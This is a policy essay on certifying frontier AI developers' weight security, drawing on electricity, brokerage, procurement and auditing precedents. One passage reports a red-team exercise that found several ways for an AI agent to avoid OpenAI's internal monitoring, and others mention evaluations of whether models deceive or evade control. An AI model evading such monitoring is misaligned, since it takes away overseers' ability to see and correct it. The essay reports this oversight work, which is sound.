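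Developers rent much of their computing power from a few cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider could write a security standard into its contracts, much as an acquiring bank does with merchants, and it already knows a lot about the data centres where the model weights are stored. But it would be inspecting its own buildings as well as its customer. The three companies also build AI models and own stakes in developers they would be policing. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

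Providers would also lose a lot by carrying out a threat to drop a developer. Suppose a developer pays a provider $10 billion a year, of which $2 billion is the provider's profit. In the earlier example, a developer's underspending raises the expected loss to other people by $1.95 billion. Even if the provider bore a tenth of that, keeping the customer would add only $195 million to its expected losses, while dropping the customer would lose it $2 billion in profit.

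A surcharge would be more believable because the provider would gain from imposing it. Adding 10% to the bill would cost the careless developer $1 billion, just above the $968 million needed to deter it if the auditors were certain to catch it. With a 50% chance of detection, the surcharge would have to be almost 20%. The developer might simply move to a cheaper provider. Providers could prevent this by agreeing on the same terms, but competition authorities would scrutinize such an agreement, and would scrutinize a joint boycott of uncertified developers even more closely.

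Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, and developers compete to get them. It could favour certified customers when chips are scarce. However, it can't take back chips it has already sold, so it could only put pressure on developers that want to buy more, whereas a card network can cut off a shop at any time. Its chief executive reportedly helped to defeat the plan for a federally supervised standards body, and in November 2025 the company agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Google designs its own chips, so Nvidia would have less influence over it than over its rivals.

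The Taiwanese company TSMC is harder to avoid, since it manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It doesn't compete with AI developers, so it is the most independent supplier. But it deals mainly with chip designers and has no experience inspecting AI companies. It would also be reluctant to offend its biggest customers over a risk it doesn't bear.

An insurer would have the best reason to care about security, because it pays when something goes wrong. The obvious precedent is NEIL, the mutual insurer of US nuclear plants. A meltdown destroys the operator's own plant, so an insurer that wants to protect the plant also protects the neighbours. But a developer can go on selling a model after it is stolen, so an insurer that covered only the developer's losses would have little reason to insist on defences against foreign spies.

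Liability insurance would come closer if courts made developers pay for the harm done with stolen models. Even then, no insurer could cover a disaster on the scale that Anthropic's policy describes, and a rich developer could go uninsured. Developers could form a mutual insurer like NEIL, but it would have five members instead of 26, and a single large claim might ruin it.

**Large customers** such as banks, hospitals and software companies already ask their suppliers for security certificates. But they mostly want to protect their own data, and a bank loses nothing directly when someone steals the model that summarises its documents. Customers could still help by demanding one recognised certificate that covers both customer data and model weights, since adding the weights would cost them little. Governments are also large customers, but a scheme that relies on their purchasing has government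 backing.

Training frontier models takes a great deal of money, so investors can press a developer to pass an audit by refusing further funding until it does. Their influence is greatest before they invest, and it shrinks as the developer's own income grows. An investor with shares in several developers has an additional reason to demand audits. If one company gets ahead by neglecting security, the investor gains on that holding but loses on the others, so it would often prefer all of them to slow down a little. Limited liability weakens investors' incentive to demand audits, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however much harm the developer causes.

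Investors and cloud providers seem the most promising candidates for pushing developers into certification, because developers repeatedly need their money and computing power. They could get most developers to join a scheme and fix ordinary weaknesses that threaten the business. They have much less reason to insist on SL4 or SL5 protection, because most of the benefit goes to people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

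## What changes when government backs an industry body?

A government has more reason than investors or cloud providers to want defences against the most capable states, and it can press for them without running the whole scheme itself. The United States has made an electricity industry body's standards legally binding, required stockbrokers to join and fund a body, and refused to buy cloud services that haven't passed a security review.

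### Four decades of voluntary electricity standards

In November 1965 a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Three years later the utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to promote voluntary common rules for running the grid. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes the system as relying entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. The utilities had a stronger mutual interest than AI developers have, because a fault on one company's lines can black out its neighbours.

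Competition weakened the arrangement in the 1990s, when utilities that had held regional monopolies began to face rivals. The western utilities concluded that they could no longer rely on voluntary compliance and designed a scheme much like the proposed FASSO. The Department of Justice, which reviewed the plan in 1999, noted that transmission line operators did not have to join and would face no sanctions if they stayed out. Operators that did join signed a standard contract to follow the criteria and had to include them in their own agreements with the power stations connected to their lines. The utilities saw the scheme as a stopgap until government regulation replaced it.

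NERC wanted a law too. In December 1997 a panel it had appointed recommended compulsory standards under federal oversight, and in February 1999 its board approved a draft bill that most of the industry supported. Several bills in Congress included the draft's text, but none passed. The disputes were mainly about how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The local control centre lacked tools that might have shown how much had failed, and its operators hadn't trained for such an emergency. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. The Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) lists seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards and calls the causes "strikingly similar"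 to those of earlier blackouts. The Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference's *After the Blackout* (2015), a Canadian government paper, adds that the investigators saw NERC's problem as a lack of independence from the industry and of authority to enforce strong standards, rather than incompetence.

Ontario had made its standards compulsory in 2002, but the blackout still hit the province because it began across the border. Strict national rules for AI developers would have a similar limit if companies abroad were careless.

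Congress finally passed a law in August 2005, using the industry's text almost word for word. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the official standards body in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in 2007.

### How NERC makes and enforces rules

Industry specialists still draft the standards, with help from NERC's staff. The draft goes to a ballot, then to NERC's board, and then to FERC. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but can't rewrite it. The U.S. Code (2014) requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. But if the industry neglects a problem, FERC can order NERC to write a standard on it.

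Six regional bodies carry out most of the audits. When one of them finds a violation, it usually negotiates a settlement with the company. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless the company requests a review or FERC opens one. FERC can also impose penalties on its own.

The 2005 law dealt with NERC's lack of independence as well as its lack of power. NERC's rules must keep it independent and spread its costs fairly among electricity users, and FERC approves its budget every year. A utility therefore can't weaken NERC by withholding money. It also can't leave, because NERC registers any company that matters to the grid, with or without its consent. SAFA, by contrast, would apparently depend on three founders who could leave.

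NERC's maximum fine in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day. In the earlier worked example, a developer that was certain to be caught would have to lose $968 million for underspending to become unprofitable. Fines at the maximum rate would reach that amount after 611 violation-days, or roughly two violations lasting ten months each. The law would therefore allow a fine large enough to deter a frontier developer.

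Actual fines have been far smaller. The record in early 2019 was $10 million, for 127 violations of the security standards over four years. The previous record was $2.7 million. NERC wrote that the lapses had "posed a serious risk" to the grid, and blamed a lack of support from management. It withheld the company's name because publishing it might have helped attackers find more weaknesses before the repairs were complete. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) cited industry sources who identified the company as Duke Energy, which declined to comment.

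Even if each violation had lasted only a day, a limit of $1 million would have allowed a fine of $127 million. Duke's revenue in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, so the actual fine equalled less than four hours of revenue. None of the violations caused a power cut, and the settlement also committed the company to an expensive overhaul of its security. Still, a developer judging the risk by this record would expect to pay about a hundredth of the amount needed to deter the company in the worked example.

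Legal power also brought paperwork, because FERC at first wanted a full record of every violation, however trivial. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone. According to First and Faugust, the backlog took staff away from urgent cases until NERC began to treat minor violations more simply. An AI scheme would have far fewer members, but its auditors could also waste time if they had to document a late form as thoroughly as an unguarded weights file.

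### Ten years to close a gap

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards with NIST's voluntary framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) found that the standards fully covered access control, only partly covered data security, staff training and risks from suppliers, and didn't cover risk management strategy.

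The standards also exempted systems below a threshold of importance from most requirements. FERC had approved that threshold without anyone studying what would happen if an attacker hit many small systems in different places at once. Such an attack could do serious damage even if every target fell below the threshold.

FERC agreed with the criticism and asked for public comments in June 2020. NERC published a study of the problem in October 2022, started work on a new standard in March 2023 and submitted it in December 2024. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved it in March 2026. At the smaller sites, companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public had objected that detection is little use without a duty to respond. FERC replied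 that companies must already have plans for responding to incidents, and left further requirements for later.

The new standard takes effect on 1 July 2029, almost ten years after GAO's warning. Some of that delay is hard to avoid. In *The Lighthouse*, an advice column from one of the regional bodies, Folkerth (2026) warns that three years may be tight for medium and large companies because they have to budget for equipment, order it and install it. But the standard was not approved until six and a half years after the warning. An AI security standard on the same timetable, begun in August 2019 when OpenAI's best model was GPT-2, would still not be in force.

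Penalties can slow the writing of rules. First and Faugust report NERC's view that companies sometimes delay a draft standard because they fear being fined for violating it. To reduce this resistance, NERC plans to suspend enforcement for a while after some new standards take effect. An AI body could do the same, provided the grace period ended soon enough for the standard to be useful before attackers changed their methods.

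### How stockbrokers came to police each other

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposal, is a private non-profit company that oversees about 3,300 American securities firms. It gained its powers in stages, and an early stage might suit AI better than the final one.

American securities dealers briefly had a legally binding code of conduct in the 1930s, but the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it in 1935. A voluntary association tried to continue the work but had little power over dealers who ignored it. In 1938 Congress let the industry form associations supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's predecessor registered as one the following year.

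Joining was still optional, but the 1938 law let members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other. A dealer who stayed out could have to pay the same price as the public, which left little room for profit. Without the law, such an agreement among competitors would have been legally risky. Congress could pass a similar law to let cloud providers agree on a surcharge for uncertified developers, while keeping certification optional.

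In 1983, Congress required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join the National Association of Securities Dealers. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC must approve most of them after a public comment period. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules directly, which gives it more control over FINRA than FERC has over NERC. Members fund FINRA through fees based on their income, staff and trading, which bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Brokers therefore pay their own inspector, as companies do under the payment card scheme, but they can't switch to a more lenient one.

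FINRA inspects each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses can be barred from the industry. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion normally ends a firm's business with the public, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

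FINRA imposed fines of about $55 million in 2022, $88 million in 2023 and $60 million in 2024. It expels only a handful of firms a year, mostly small ones, and bars far more individuals. Its largest penalty, in June 2021, was against the trading app Robinhood, for misleading customers and for system failures that locked them out of their accounts, among other things. Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $13 million in compensation. The fine was about 6% of its 2020 revenue, making it roughly 150 times as large as Duke's relative to company size.

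These powers didn't stop Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. A Texas brokerage that FINRA supervised sold certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua, and the bank paid earlier investors with later investors' money. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned the organisation between 2003 and 2005. Staff didn't pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that they had authority over a foreign bank's certificates.

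The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that examiners in Texas had suspected a fraud since 1997, but the agency didn't shut the business down until 2009. Government backing gives an industry body a supervisor, but both can miss the same problem. The doubt about authority is especially relevant to AI because a certifier responsible only for a developer's released models might ignore a warning about an unreleased one, or about a copy in a foreign data centre.

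### What a private AI body would lack

A private AI body could copy NERC's committees and FINRA's inspections. It couldn't give itself the legal powers in this table.

| | NERC | FINRA | A body that relies on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Every company that matters to the grid | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Companies that sign |
| Who can correct its rules | FERC can reject a rule or order a new one | The SEC can reject or change a rule | Only its own members, unless they give outsiders a vote |
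| What happens if a company refuses an audit | It breaks the law | It can lose the right to do business | It loses the certificate |
| Heaviest penalty | $1.58 million per violation per day | Expulsion from the industry | Decertification, and any agreed damages that a court will enforce |

A private body would also have less protection in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The Court held that the exchange could be liable under competition law because it had given him no chance to defend himself. But in 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from a competition lawsuit because Congress had put the SEC in charge of reviewing them. Courts also generally protect FINRA from claims for damages over its disciplinary decisions. If SAFA expelled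 a developer or told its members to avoid one, it could have to defend the decision in an expensive lawsuit. Fair hearings would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't give SAFA the protection of an agency's supervision.

### The government as a customer

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) decides which cloud services are secure enough for American federal agencies. The White House budget office created it in 2011 so that a supplier wouldn't need a separate review for every agency. An accredited assessor tests the service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and agencies can then reuse the results.

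The reviews became slow and expensive. Suppliers told GAO for a 2024 report that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. Most also needed an agency to sponsor them, which was difficult for a company with no federal customers. The final review alone could take more than a year.

Congress put FedRAMP into law in 2022. In March 2025 its managers announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents, and lets some suppliers apply without a sponsor. They approved more than 100 services in the 2025 financial year, over twice as many as the year before, and reported that the wait at the final stage had fallen to about five weeks. A wait that short removes one of the main objections to using such a programme for AI, but it isn't evidence that the approved services are more secure.

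FedRAMP's main sanction is to withdraw an authorisation, which is hard to do when agencies depend on the supplier. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department through Microsoft's cloud email service. A federal review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The government kept using Microsoft because it couldn't easily replace the email system. The card networks have the same difficulty cutting off a supermarket chain.

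### RAND's plan for AI suppliers

Mitch and colleagues propose a version of FedRAMP for AI developers, called SecureAI. The White House budget office would issue a memo, and procurement officials would add a clause to federal contracts, so the plan wouldn't need a new act of Congress. The FedRAMP office would assign each model a level according to how agencies would use it. The developer would choose an accredited assessor to test the model's security and submit a security plan, and the office would decide whether to grant authorisation. An authorisation might last two years, with regular scans and audits, and a reassessment after any major change to the model.

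The lowest level, for uses such as personnel records, would require the equivalent of RAND's SL1 to SL3. The middle level, for data such as law enforcement records, would require SL4, and the highest, for secret and top secret data, would require SL5. A developer that didn't fix a problem could lose the right to take on new federal work and eventually its whole authorisation. According to the study, security and compliance would probably be better under SecureAI than under the industry-run FASSO, but worse than under a law covering every high-risk developer.

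The levels fit the government's needs as a customer better than the public's. An agency mainly wants to know that nobody has tampered with its model or can read its data. But a thief who copies the weights gets the same dangerous abilities whether the agency used the model for personnel records or for military planning. A developer might also protect the government's copy at SL5 and leave its commercial copy at SL3, and a spy would then steal the commercial one. The plan would protect the public much better if the required level depended on what the model can do and applied to every copy of the weights.

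The top level, SL5, also poses a practical problem because no developer can reach it yet. Until one can, agencies would have to keep AI away from secret data or grant exceptions. Exceptions for the standard's most important users would make it hard to enforce on anyone else.

### How much would a developer lose?

In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so even the full amount, received within the year, would have been only about 1.5% of it. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's use of their chatbots for a dollar.

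Suppose a developer keeps half of its federal revenue as profit. Losing $200 million a year in federal sales would then cost it $100 million a year, and its losses would take almost ten years to reach the $968 million needed in the worked example. If it sold $1 billion a year to the government, its losses would reach that amount after two years of exclusion. Sales that large are possible, since federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, but direct sales were far lower in 2025.

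The government has more influence through its contractors. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, saying the decision could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year because military contractors might stop using its models. Anthropic had reason to emphasise the damage, but if its estimate was even roughly right, a rule that covered contractors as well as agencies could deter a developer from underspending on security. SecureAI, as proposed, covers only the models that agencies use.

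The dispute also shows a risk in relying on a large buyer. It was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not how well Anthropic secured them. If officials can cut off a well-defended developer for reasons unrelated to security, an authorisation is worth less and developers have less reason to pay for one. A purchasing scheme would need published criteria and an independent appeals process before companies could count on it to reward good security.

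### What had to come first

The electricity industry had a draft law by 1999, but it took the 2003 blackout to get it through Congress. The law passed in 2005 and the first binding standards followed in 2007, almost 39 years after the industry founded its council. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress took until 1938 to authorise the brokers' scheme and until 1983 to make membership compulsory.

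Government backing through purchasing took effect much faster. The first cloud supplier passed FedRAMP's review in December 2012, a year after the White House created the programme. The government was already planning to move its computing to the cloud, so it didn't need a disaster or a new law to start the programme.

A purchasing rule for frontier AI could probably start about as quickly, because the assessors, the office and the basic controls already exist. It would still need support from the White House, which has shelved one plan for overseeing AI standards.

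## Can auditors paid by the developers be trusted?

A purchasing rule, a law and an industry certificate would all need someone to check a developer's security claims on site. Under FedRAMP and the payment card scheme, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports problems may lose the client to a more lenient firm, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. This can distort the results even without bribery, because an auditor hoping for next year's contract may accept an explanation it should have questioned further.

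The proposed schemes for AI don't solve this problem. FASSO would accredit its auditors, but RAND's design leaves open who would pick and pay them. Under SecureAI, each developer would pick its own auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

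An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently no longer taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and changed the system for about half of them, chosen at random.

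| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

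The colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two groups. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

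Pollution also fell at the reformed plants. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme readings. Honest audits would change behavior less under a scheme like SAFA, which has no stated penalties.

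In a research summary, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors under the usual system found 7% of plants over the particulate limit, when the true share was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they exposed only about 12% of the violators. In the earlier example, a developer with a 12% chance of exposure would have to lose about $8.2 billion if caught to make cheating unprofitable, compared with $1.94 billion at a 50% chance.

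The trial has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show which of them worked, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Auditing factories in Gujarat is also very different from auditing data centres in Texas. But the auditors cheated despite an existing three-year limit on working for one plant, so making developers change auditors every few years would probably not be enough.

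### How often should someone check the auditors?

A simple model shows why repeat checks might have to be more frequent in AI. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth v in future profit, and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If the auditor reports it, that client leaves and the auditor keeps (n − 1)v. If the auditor hides it, a repeat check exposes the lie with probability b, and the auditor then loses its accreditation and all its clients. On average it keeps (1 − b)nv. Honesty pays better if

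(n − 1)v > (1 − b)nv, which simplifies to b > 1/n.

A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants, and a team with all 15 had reason to be honest if the chance of exposure was above about 7%. For an auditor whose only clients were SAFA's three founders, the chance would have to be above 33%, and for one with two clients, above 50%. If the client can't dismiss the auditor, honesty doesn't lose the auditor any business, so in this model any chance of exposure is enough. A small industry therefore has more to gain than a large one from taking the choice of auditor away from the companies.

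In the model, a repeat check reliably exposes a lie. This assumption is reasonable for smoke, since a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but less so for security, where a second team of hackers might get in by luck or by a route that didn't exist the week before. A certifier could instead plant known weaknesses and count how many the auditor reports.

### Scanners that certify a broken shop

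In the payment card industry, shops that accept cards online must have a firm scan their systems from outside for weaknesses every three months, and the shop chooses and pays the firm. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working online shop, planted 35 flaws in it, and bought or tried out scans from six firms. Four of the firms were approved by the card industry's standards council, which requires applicants to pass a test on a similar mock system.

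An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. The best scanner found 21 and the worst found 7. The researchers then fixed only the flaws that each firm required them to, and asked for another scan.

| Scanner | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws still present when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved, $2,995 and $495 a year (shared scanning system) | 17 | 18 |
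| Approved, $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Not approved, $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved, $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six firms certified a shop with major flaws. For example, it was still sending customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, which none of the scanners had detected. Some firms also reported a database open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but passed the shop anyway. The firms may have missed the first flaw through incompetence, but passing the shop after finding the second looks more like leniency.

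The most expensive scan was not the strictest. A shop that wanted an easy pass could have paid $495 for the same system that another firm sold for $2,995.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran gentler tests on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. The scans are cheap and automatic, and the study didn't examine the on-site audits that the largest merchants need. The four approved firms are also a small sample of the 97 on the council's list in 2019. But all four had passed the council's entrance test, so a frontier AI scheme should keep testing its auditors after accrediting them.

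### The Pentagon gives up on self-attestation

An auditor with a conflict of interest may still be better than no auditor. Since the end of 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. The Pentagon mostly took their word that they complied, until its 2019 audit found that contractors had skipped basic measures. From late 2020 contractors also had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110.

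One Massachusetts contractor, MorseCorp, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant put the score at −142. MorseCorp didn't correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The consultant gave an honest score even though MorseCorp had hired it. A company has good reason to want frank advice in private, but an auditor comes under pressure when the result decides whether the client keeps a contract.

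The Pentagon's replacement is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. At its lowest level, contractors still assess themselves. At the middle level, most will need an outside assessor to check all 110 requirements every three years. At the highest level, which adds 24 requirements to protect against advanced attackers, government staff assess the contractors.

The contractor chooses and pays its outside assessor. However, an assessor can't certify a company it advised in the previous three years, and government staff must inspect the assessor's own security.

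The programme has been slow to take effect. CMMC clauses began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly requiring self-assessments. Under the rule, contracts would generally require outside assessments at the middle level from 10 November 2026, more than seven years after the audit, and the programme is due to be fully in place in November 2028. The Pentagon estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need an outside assessment, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to provide one in the autumn of 2025. Assessors with a long queue have less reason to please any one client, but more reason to rush. It is too early to tell whether the programme has made contractors' secrets safer.

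### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have started giving outsiders access without a law or certification scheme requiring it. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It began with the evaluator METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators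 get less access and narrower rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how models behave or work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
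|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain removals | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace |

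Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI under conditions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

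NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

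Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. He is warier of Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The prospect of being bought by a client gives an auditor a much larger conflict of interest than the hope of another year's fee.

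### Does it help that the evaluators work for free?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. This removes the usual conflict of interest over fees, but METR still depends on access that the developer can withdraw. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce can see.

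Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can dismiss it at will, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

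The criticism of METR's authority is fair, and Gyges is right that friendship can bias an auditor as much as money. But METR's work so far doesn't look like a whitewash. In October 2026 it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and discovered that the company wasn't monitoring an important type of training at all when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such training run for its most capable models.

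Developers' power to redact audit reports may be a bigger problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still have to trust conclusions they can't fully check.

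### What would carry over to security audits?

These agreements mostly concern whether models deceive people, evade control or speed up research. A security audit would need different people, such as hackers, hardware engineers and specialists in insider espionage. METR's tests of OpenAI's monitoring come closest to such an audit, because the researchers looked for ways around a defence instead of only reading about it.

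The right to disclose refusals would apply unchanged to security audits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. A security auditor could likewise reveal that a developer had refused to let it test a data centre, without describing the building.

Other terms would do more damage in security. A developer's most valuable weights often belong to a model that only its own staff use, so a published audit result that left out such models could give a false impression of safety. Letting auditors interview only pre-approved employees would be even worse, because the list would probably exclude the people they most need to meet, such as a dissatisfied engineer who knows that dozens of former contractors can still log in.

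Free work won't be enough to audit every developer's security. METR and Transluce are charities, and serious attempts to break into several companies would occupy large teams for months. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so somebody will have to pay for many more auditors.

The fullest proposal for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who wrote the essay on security doomers. AVERI develops standards for audits but doesn't aim to conduct them. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company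 tries to deceive the auditor.

AVERI's levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves, while RAND's rate how strong an attacker the defences can stop. A certificate needs both, because a developer might have weak SL2 defences that an auditor has examined thoroughly, or might claim SL4 based on a two-week visit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, help the government assess models' hacking abilities. These centres could examine developers' security too. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But the Defense Department, which would designate them for the task, is also a large customer of AI companies and has had a dispute with Anthropic, so developers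 might fairly ask for some protection against a politically motivated audit.

### Keeping the findings from thieves

Publishing a detailed security audit could show thieves where the weak points are. The same worry led NERC to withhold the name of the utility it fined in 2019. Restaurant inspectors can publish everything because their findings don't help anyone break in.

In the software industry, people who find a security flaw usually delay publishing it so that the maker can fix it first. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' programs, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for its assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. A 90-day limit works for software that the maker can repair with an update, but a building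 without proper shielding or a chip with a design flaw may take years to replace, so some findings would have to stay secret much longer.

Auditors are also a target for theft, because a firm that inspects five developers would hold a list of the weak points of all five. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and a security auditor could do the same and leave its detailed notes there. But the developer could then watch what the auditor looks at, and might rush to tidy up before the next visit. Keeping a sealed copy of the notes with the certifier would at least stop the developer from altering them afterwards.

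A lenient auditor is harder to spot when its reports are secret. If a company's accounts turn out to be false, investors can check the published audit for what the auditor missed, but customers can't do that with a secret report on a data centre. A second team with access to the full report would therefore have to check the auditor's work. A public version could still give the security level tested, the systems covered, the dates, the number of days the testers spent, and any requests that the developer refused.

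### Choosing and paying the auditors

The evidence supports several choices for a security scheme, whether the industry or the government runs it.

1. The certifier should assign auditors by lot from an accredited pool. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping spies and rivals' friends out, but the certifier can vet the pool in advance and let its dispute panel rule on objections.
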